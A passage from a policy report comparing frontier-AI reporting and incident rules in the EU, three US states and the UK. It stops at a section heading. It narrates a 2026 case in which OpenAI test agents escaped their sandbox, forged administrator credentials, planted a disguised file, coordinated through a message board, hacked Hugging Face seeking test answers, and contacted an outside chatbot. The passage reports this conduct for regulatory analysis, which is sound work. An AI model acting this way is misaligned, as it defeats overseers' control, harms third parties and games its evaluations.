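Computing has become cheaper, so models well behind the frontier can now pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But training has also become more efficient, and the threshold may need to be lowered because developers need less compute to build a dangerous model. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to rely more on its power to designate individual models, and it will need to know enough about the models below it to decide which to designate.

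## Reports due when a model is trained and released

Only the EU requires a frontier developer to tell officials that it is training a new model. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish documents on the day they release a model and to submit confidential summaries of the risks from models that their own staff use. The UK requires no reports at any stage.

A hypothetical company headquartered in San Francisco shows how these duties fit together. It has revenue of $5 billion a year and already sells a frontier model. On 4 January 2027 it approves a plan to train a new model using 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above every threshold. It intends to release the model in Europe, the US and Britain on 1 June 2027.

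### The notice to the European Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will pass the EU threshold. On 4 January the company already knows this from its plan, so the notice is due by 18 January, perhaps before training has started.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. A short description of the chips and the length of the training run would probably be enough. It can't include test results, because there is no model to test yet. If the company doesn't send a notice and the European Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission can still classify it as posing systemic risk. The notice is not public. Outsiders learn of the model when the Commission adds it to its published list, and the Act sets no deadline for adding it.

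No American official receives anything comparable in January. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly notices that would have given the federal government similar information. The state laws do not require developers to announce training runs.

### The safety framework

Article 55 sets out the main duties for models with systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model, and the computers that hold it, from intruders, and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes these duties in more detail for companies that sign it, as this company has.

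The first document the chapter requires is a safety framework. In it the company has to describe:

- the levels of risk it uses to judge a model, and why it considers some of them acceptable;
- the safeguards it would need at each level;
- the points during development at which it will run quick tests, such as after a certain amount of training compute;
- when it expects to build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now;
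- who in the company is responsible for each part of this work.

A signatory must settle its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. If it sends its notice on 18 January, the framework is due by 15 February. The signatory must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, by 22 February. It must review the framework at least once a year.

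METR (2025) has published a free template for a framework that follows the Code. It has separate sections on topics such as security, the quality of the company's tests and independent assessors, so a properly completed framework will contain much more than a statement of principles.

California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites since 1 January 2026, so a developer releasing a new model should already have one. The requirement comes from California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law lists ten topics that the framework must address, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally.

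California's framework covers a narrower range of dangers than the European one. The state defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Code also covers weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and it adds harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change large numbers of people's beliefs by deception. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

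California gives the public more access to the framework than the EU does. The Code requires a signatory to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, the company must publish the framework itself, though it can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety if published. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

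California's law also requires the company to comply with its own framework. Breaking a once-voluntary promise, such as not releasing a model until outside experts have tested it, could now lead to a penalty. The company can still drop the promise, but if that is an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because companies write these promises themselves, a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise less.

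### When staff use the model before release

By April an early version of the model can write good software, and the company's engineers start using it. Customers don't have it, so the company doesn't have to publish release documents yet, but it does have to give the states some information. Every three months a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

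This is one of the more useful duties in the state laws because officials can learn about a dangerous model before customers have it. However, the company only has to summarise "any" assessments it has carried out, and this part of the law does not require it to carry one out each quarter. The company's framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, so the value of the summaries depends on what the company promised there.

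The company can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have the same three-month duty, but officials there must agree to any different schedule.

European officials may know less than Californian ones at this point. They have the January notice and the framework. The Code requires the company to run some tests during training, but it does not have to send the results until release, though the AI Office can ask for them earlier.

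### The Model Report

The company's main safety document in Europe is the Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, the AI Office should receive it before the model goes on the market. Under the Code, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and how much margin for error it has allowed. It must also identify the conditions that would make this explanation untrue.

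Suppose the company believes the model is safe to release because it cannot plan a complete cyber attack without expert help. The company would have to report the tests behind that belief and what would change its mind, such as a new prompting technique that makes the model much better at planning. It also has to attach at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This requirement is sensible because an average score can hide a badly designed test, which officials can often spot by reading a few answers.

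The report must cover how the company decided to release the model and whether outsiders influenced that decision. It must also include any reports from independent evaluators. If the company didn't use independent evaluators, it must justify that.

A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The signatory still has to provide an interim report by release day, with its reasons for going ahead. In this example, the interim report would be due on 1 June and the full one by 22 June, so customers could have the model for three weeks before officials saw most of the test evidence.

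The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The public may see only a summary of the report, on the same terms as the summary of the framework.

### Technical documentation and training data

Article 53 also requires companies to write technical documentation on how they trained and tested each general-purpose model, including models without systemic risk. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, compute used and energy consumed. For models with systemic risk, it must also describe the company's evaluations and adversarial tests in detail. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the relevant chapter of the Act.

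Under the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories must give the AI Office the technical documentation on request, but they don't have to send it to anyone on release day. They must also give useful information to "downstream providers", which are companies that build products on the model. A hospital software firm, for example, needs to know what the model can and can't do before using it to summarise patients' records. If such a firm asks for more information, the signatory has 14 days to answer.

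Two of the Article 53 duties concern copyright. The company must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model, using a template from the AI Office. This summary is the only document about an individual model that the Act itself requires the company to publish. It helps authors and publishers check whether the company used their work, but it contains little about whether the model is dangerous.

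Because the company is American, Article 54 requires it to appoint a representative in the EU before release. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and deals with the authorities on the company's behalf.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code does not change a company's duties under Articles 52, 53 and 55, but the European Commission says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

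European Commission records from September 2026 list 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from building frontier models and only need to follow the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

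xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It has to send Model Reports like any other signatory, but must find its own way to show that it complies on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, the company argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken a wrong turn on AI. Meta still has to notify the Commission about its largest models, test them, reduce their risks and write the technical documentation.

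A company that has not signed the Code must be ready to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, but it does not have to produce a Model Report in the Code's format or deliver it by release day. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information than signatories do.

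Refusing to sign could therefore create more work for Meta than signing. Officials could also know less on release day, because Meta does not have to send its test results until the Commission asks for them.

### The transparency report in California

The company must publish a transparency report on its website by 1 June. California requires one for every new frontier model and every "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

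Smaller frontier developers only have to report the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers, so a company with $400 million in revenue could comply with a single page even if its model were better at hacking than any other on the market.

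The company in the example has more than $500 million in revenue, so its report must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and their results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow its framework.

The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for a summary. It encourages but does not require companies to match the industry's best practice. A developer can put the information in an existing model card or system card (a longer version). Many large developers already published such cards, so for them the law made an existing practice mandatory and added a deadline. A company can no longer publish a model card three weeks after releasing the model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

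The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban gives readers more reason to trust a company's claims, but it does less to prevent omissions, because a company can often leave out an unfavourable result without making a false statement.

### What New York and Illinois add

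Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which then had to pass a second bill to make them. She signed that bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The changes brought New York's law much closer to California's. The 2025 version would have banned developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces that version entirely with a disclosure law that contains no such ban.

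Morrison Foerster describes the framework and transparency report requirements in California and New York as identical. The wording differs slightly. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. A New York official could use that state's wording to reject a vague framework, but a company can probably publish the same documents for both states.

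New York's main addition is a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must have in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers who owns the company, where its offices are and whom officials should contact. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes significantly, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

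This is closer to a register of companies than to a licence, because developers do not have to say anything about safety in the statement, and the law does not mention any grounds on which officials could refuse it. Its practical benefit is that officials will have a list of the developers the law covers, with a named contact at each one.

The statements go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which mostly regulates banks and insurers. Alston & Bird points out that the department can now oversee large AI developers outside the financial sector. The office can also write rules that require developers to file further reports, including by sending it their safety frameworks directly. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so New York's requirements could become stricter than California's without another law.

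Illinois' governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's requirements. It requires a disclosure statement too, but every year. Large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework. From that date, they must also hire independent auditors, which neither of the other states requires.

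The start date of the Illinois transparency report is less certain. The law firm McDermott says the transparency requirements start in 2028, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly applies that date only to the framework and the audits and sets no delayed start for the report. That text is the version the state senate passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the House then passed the bill and records no further amendments, so the final wording should be the same. On this reading, the company needs a transparency report for Illinois when it releases its model in June 2027.

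A developer's Californian report would nearly satisfy Illinois law, which also requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that researchers can use software to compare companies' claims. That could be valuable if developers report comparable results, but the law doesn't create a standard set of tests. If one company reported a percentage and another wrote that its model was "low risk", the software would have little to compare.

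### What Britain receives

No British law requires the company to file a notice, a framework or a report on the model before or after release. The company would normally let AISI test the model, by agreement, some weeks before 1 June. It might also share some of its own test results to save AISI from repeating work. The company can also follow a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, which DSIT published in early 2025.

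British officials can read whatever the company publishes for California, New York and Illinois, but they have no right to see the Model Report or the confidential summaries of internal risks. Those documents contain much of what an official would most want to know, such as why the company thought the remaining risks were acceptable. The state laws do not prevent the company from sending British officials copies of its own reports, but it is not obliged to do so.

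### Updates after release

In September 2027 the company lets customers connect the model to their email and leave it working for days at a time. The weights have not changed, but the model can now do much more without supervision.

Under the Code, the company must update its Model Report when something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. Giving a model new tools or letting it use more computing power can do this, in which case the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change. Developments outside the company can also require an update. For example, if independent researchers found an easy way past the model's safeguards, the company would need to revise the report within a reasonable time. The AI Office should get each new version within five business days of its completion.

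It's harder to tell whether the email feature would require a new transparency report in California. That depends on whether the company has released a "substantially modified version" of the model, and each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides this. A company could define the term narrowly to avoid writing reports, but it would have to do so in public. New York and Illinois use the same approach.

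A signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months while the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market. For this model, the first update would be due by 1 December 2027. The company can skip an update if the model's abilities and the ways people can use it haven't changed, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The state laws require the company to review its framework every year and to keep sending the summaries of internal risks, but they don't require regular updates to reports on individual models.

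### How detailed the published frameworks are

Developers were publishing frameworks before California required them, and the frameworks varied greatly. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. It also included three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but listed no framework for any of them. The five Western frameworks dated from April to September 2025, so they show what companies considered adequate shortly before California's duty began. The comparison does not measure how much the duty has improved frameworks since.

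OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined its danger levels by what a model would let people do. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had to put strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the "Critical" level also needed safeguards during development.

xAI's framework, from August 2025, used numbers. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions, for example about making chemical weapons. For loss of control, it wanted them to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict what it believes when someone puts pressure on it.

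xAI's targets are easier for an outsider to check, at least if the company publishes its results. But a model that refuses 96% of forbidden questions may still hold all the dangerous knowledge, and a patient attacker might find a way to get it. A model that lies 40% of the time would pass the other test, which hardly seems reassuring. OpenAI's definition is closer to the actual danger, though experts could argue for months over what counts as "meaningful" help.

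Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also used levels of dangerous ability. It added a level for harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code includes and California's law does not. The company had signed the Code two months earlier and may have had it in mind.

All three approaches would probably satisfy California's law, which only requires a company to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds. The Code is stricter and requires signatories to define levels of risk by what a model can do. Refusal rates mostly measure how well the safeguards work, so xAI seems to need capability-based risk levels as well for its European framework.

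The table shows what the company in the example would owe at each step.

| Step | EU (signatory of the Code) | California | New York | Illinois | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or starting training | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; not public | Nothing | Nothing about the individual model | Nothing about the individual model | Nothing |
| Registering the company | Representative in the EU before release | Nothing | Disclosure statement every two years; names of filers public | Disclosure statement every year; names of filers public | Nothing |
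| Safety framework | To the AI Office within five business days of completion; public summary if necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions, from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Internal use | Tests during training; results not due until release | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | Nothing |
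| Release | Model Report to the AI Office; technical documentation on request; public summary of training data | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report, partly machine-readable | Access for AISI by agreement |
| Major change to the model | Updated Model Report | New transparency report if "substantially modified" | New transparency report if "substantially modified" | New transparency report if "substantially modified" | By agreement |
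| Regular review | Model Report every six months, with exceptions; framework every year | Framework every year | Framework every year | Framework every year, from 2028 | Nothing |

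## Reports due when something goes wrong

The EU and California already require frontier developers to report certain accidents and attacks. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, when the Illinois law also takes effect. The UK has no incident-reporting rule written for AI developers. Most of these duties apply only after a death, an injury or a large loss of property. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to any government.

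### What counts as an incident

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

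The word "indirectly" makes this definition fairly broad. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine and the patient dies, the chatbot has at least indirectly led to the death.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay". The Article doesn't set a number of days, but the Code of Practice does. The Code also sets a separate deadline for serious cyber security breaches, such as cyber attacks or the theft of a model's weights, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list.

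Article 73 of the Act sets different deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives these as two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm. They apply to a frontier developer only if it also provides a high-risk system.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

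- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

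Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests.

If an AI agent running a factory's pumps flooded the building, causing $20 million of damage but no injuries, this would probably count as serious harm to property in the EU. In California, the damage would fall far below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of a catastrophic risk, so the developer would not have to report it unless the model had deceived the developer.

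Illinois defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the three states' incident rules are broadly similar. A company's lawyers will probably reach the same conclusion in all three states about whether an event is serious enough to report, but they will have much less time to decide in New York and Illinois than in California.

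### Deadlines, recipients and follow-up

The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of this is enough. California's start when the developer discovers the incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. (A committee analysis by the California State Assembly instead counts from the incident itself, but the law refers to discovery.)

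| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: critical infrastructure disrupted | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code: serious cyber security breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
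| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable public safety body |
| New York | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | State emergency agency and attorney general |

The Illinois reporting period starts once the developer learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In a large company, an engineer may see the evidence weeks before a senior manager understands it, and in Illinois the engineer's knowledge would probably start the reporting period. In California, a company has more room to argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until someone recognised it as one.

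A Californian report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing the event, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same information. In California, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

The Code asks for much more. The initial report must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

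Companies may hesitate to report because a report could become evidence against them in court. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm is unsure whether that will hold in practice. The paper also explains that the Commission wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong because evidence is often scattered across systems, and routine processes may overwrite it before the company knows it is needed.

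California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general can pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Members of the public can also submit incident reports in California and New York, which could help when the victim of an attack notices it before the developer does.

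The public usually won't see what developers file. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, though the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The state laws do not require a developer to warn organisations that its model has harmed. To find out, they have to rely on the developer's goodwill, other laws such as those on data breaches, or their own security staff.

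### What a developer must report in Britain

A frontier developer operating in Britain has some reporting duties under general laws. The most important comes from the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law. An organisation responsible for personal data must tell the data protection regulator about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A developer that lost its British customers' chat histories to a hacker would almost certainly have to report the breach.

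The 2018 regulations on network and information systems give cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces 72 hours to report an incident that substantially affects their service. A developer that also sells cloud computing would have to report a long failure of that service, whether or not a rogue AI agent caused it.

Neither law requires a developer to report that a model has escaped from a test, deceived its operators or learned how to build a weapon. If a developer's agents broke into a British hospital's systems and read patients' records, the hospital would have to report the breach. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to report it if the agents copied the records onto the developer's servers, because the developer might then be responsible for that data too. The AI-agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could eventually close part of this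 gap.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's August technical report on the break-in starts its account more than two months before the attack, when the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to customers, and an internal research model that it never meant to release. It ran the tests in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep agents off the internet, and switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

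| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store, and shut it down |
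| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report |

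Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did that an AI agent had carried out the attack. In its first disclosure, quoted in Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the company described an intrusion driven "end to end" by an autonomous system, but it did not know whose system it was. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. They found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the tests.

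How OpenAI found out matters for any reporting deadline that runs from discovery. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over this attack and others. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives the company's own alert on 19 July as the starting point. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, says the two investigations met when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI therefore seems to have found the misbehaviour itself but needed Hugging Face's help to connect it with the attack.

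OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. Their 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together through the message board. OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it leaves out the warnings in May and June and the company's response after 13 July. A regulator would probably most want to examine those periods, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

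### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The AI Act's duties already applied to OpenAI in July, although the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. The internal research model did most of the damage, but it was never on the European market, so it probably fell outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale but played a smaller part. Agents using it ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied a few rows of a private dataset.

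Nobody died, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, so the strongest argument for a European report is the Code's category for serious cyber security breaches. If that category applies, OpenAI's first report to the AI Office was due by 25 July, five days after it linked its agents to the attack. This is an inference from the Code, and OpenAI could dispute it because the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI could also point out that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, so the version involved was not quite the product it sold.

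California's law was also in force. The categories that require a death or an injury don't apply, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category left is deception. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and, in a separate attack on the company's own systems, planted a file under a trusted name. Both tricks got past controls that OpenAI had set up. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to complete their tests, and that getting past a control is different from deceiving the people who set it up.

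The exclusion for tests that provoke deception probably would not help OpenAI, because it designed the tests to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would fool its own staff. The agents also attacked another company without human direction, which is quite close to California's description of a catastrophic risk. The case for reporting looks somewhat stronger than the case against, assuming the research model was trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model. The deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI made the connection. California's 24-hour rule would not have applied, since nothing suggests that anyone's life was in danger.

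The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. If they had been, and if the attack qualified, OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report it. In Britain, OpenAI probably had nothing to report, since it found no effect on its customers' data. The duty to report a data breach there falls on the victim, so Hugging Face might have had to report one if the attack exposed personal information about British users.

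It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with California or the AI Office. Californian filings are secret, so OpenAI could have filed one there without outsiders knowing. The state's annual summary, due from 2027, may show how many reports it received but will not name the companies.

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a legal duty would not have made the first announcement earlier. It might have produced a fuller account sooner. Under the Code, an initial report on 25 July would have required an update by 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its technical report. The AI Office could also have asked about the weeks before the attack at a time when OpenAI had made few details public.

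Bonta wanted more information than OpenAI had published. He opened a formal investigation in September and sent the company a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who pointed to OpenAI's technical report, independent review and notices to the organisations affected. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

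### Incidents that come to light late

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such break-outs weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to a system at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Bonta's complaint also lists foreign government databases containing sensitive health information among the agents' targets.

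If those dates are correct, OpenAI told Australia between ten and 40 days after learning of the access. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay by one to five weeks. California's 15-day limit would have shortened it only if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August. Neither rule would have affected the time between June and August, when the company did not know what its agents had done.

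These American and European rules also would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because the reports go to officials in California, New York, Illinois or the EU. California officials could have passed the warning to the US federal government, which could have passed it to the Australian government. A reporting law could instead require the developer to tell the victim directly, which would be much quicker.

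On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company found the break-ins by reviewing earlier tests. Deadlines that run from discovery do not penalise this kind of delay, because a company that finds an April incident in July still meets the deadline if it then reports promptly.

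It would be unfair to penalise a company for failing to report something it did not know about, but the rule also means that a developer that never searches its old records can appear safer than one that does and may find incidents it has to report. The laws address this only indirectly. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The Code requires signatories to have methods for finding serious incidents. A company could satisfy either requirement with a fairly modest monitoring system.

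It is also doubtful whether break-ins like Anthropic's would count as reportable incidents in California. If a model attacks a real company because someone set up the test wrongly, it may have mistaken the company for a practice target. In that case it has deceived nobody, and unless someone gets hurt, none of the four categories fits.

### Why near misses are hard to define

OpenAI's agents showed several warning signs before they reached Hugging Face. The company missed some and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Safety regulators in other industries, such as aviation, collect reports of this kind of event.

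The EU's rules mostly don't cover near misses. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) pointed out that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and contains no duty to report one that isn't serious. The Code calls for data from signatories on near misses only where these seem connected to a serious incident, by which time the harm has usually happened.

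California's deception category can cover a near miss in which a model tricks its developer, the most worrying kind of warning. New York's and Illinois's laws may be able to do the same. The deception category probably would not cover the agents that reached the internet in May, because they used a flaw in the software store, which a company could reasonably call a technical failure rather than deception. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks might include such an event, but only if the company had assessed it as part of a catastrophic risk.

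Writing a better definition is difficult, partly because developers want models to misbehave in tests. A cyber security test checks whether a model can break into computer systems. If the model breaks into a dummy server inside the sandbox, the test has worked and officials don't need a report. The test has gone wrong if the model breaks into the sandbox's own controls, but the two events may look similar in the logs. OpenAI's staff faced this problem on 27 June, when they correctly traced the strange activity to a test and concluded that the test could go on.

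Deciding what "could have" caused serious harm is just as hard. On 20 September an OpenAI agent allegedly escaped from its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but the training run continued for two hours. The contact may only have been an attempt to get help with the agent's task. An official might still regard it as a near miss, since an agent that can reach a chatbot may also be able to reach a hospital's computer systems, but engineers who knew which connections were open might disagree.

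A rule could avoid this guesswork by covering any event in which a model reaches a system its developer had not authorised it to use, even if it does no damage there. This would be easier to apply, because a company can usually check where its agents connected. It would have covered the internet access in May, the takeover of the software store in late June and the escape in September. It would also have covered Anthropic's break-ins, which may not have involved deception.

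The drawback is the number of reports. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the lawsuit but had allegedly admitted more than 80 to investigators. Many of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, and the total does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Officials could still read 80 short reports from each of a handful of developers. The greater danger is that companies would send so many routine notices that officials overlooked an important one. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring a quarterly list of minor events and a prompt report when an agent reaches another organisation's systems or takes over the developer's own.

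On 16 September OpenAI voluntarily published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. That is a lower threshold for disclosure than any of the laws sets. But the company wrote the framework, can change it and decides which incidents qualify.

Under a near-miss rule, the length of the deadline could determine whether officials receive a report before or after an attack. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over the software store. A report due within 72 hours would have reached officials by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack was over.

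## How reports are checked and enforced

The EU has the strongest legal powers to check what frontier AI developers report. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on their attorneys general, who can take a company to court. The UK relies on cooperation and on a few regulators whose powers cover related subjects such as personal data. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines against frontier developers, and no court was known to have imposed a penalty under the state reporting laws.

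Banning misleading reports is easier than spotting them. Suppose a developer's Model Report is true but leaves out a test result showing that the model planned a cyber attack without expert help. An official reading the report would have no reason to suspect a gap. Officials might still find the result by asking for test records, by testing the model themselves, or through an auditor or an employee.

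### Demands for information

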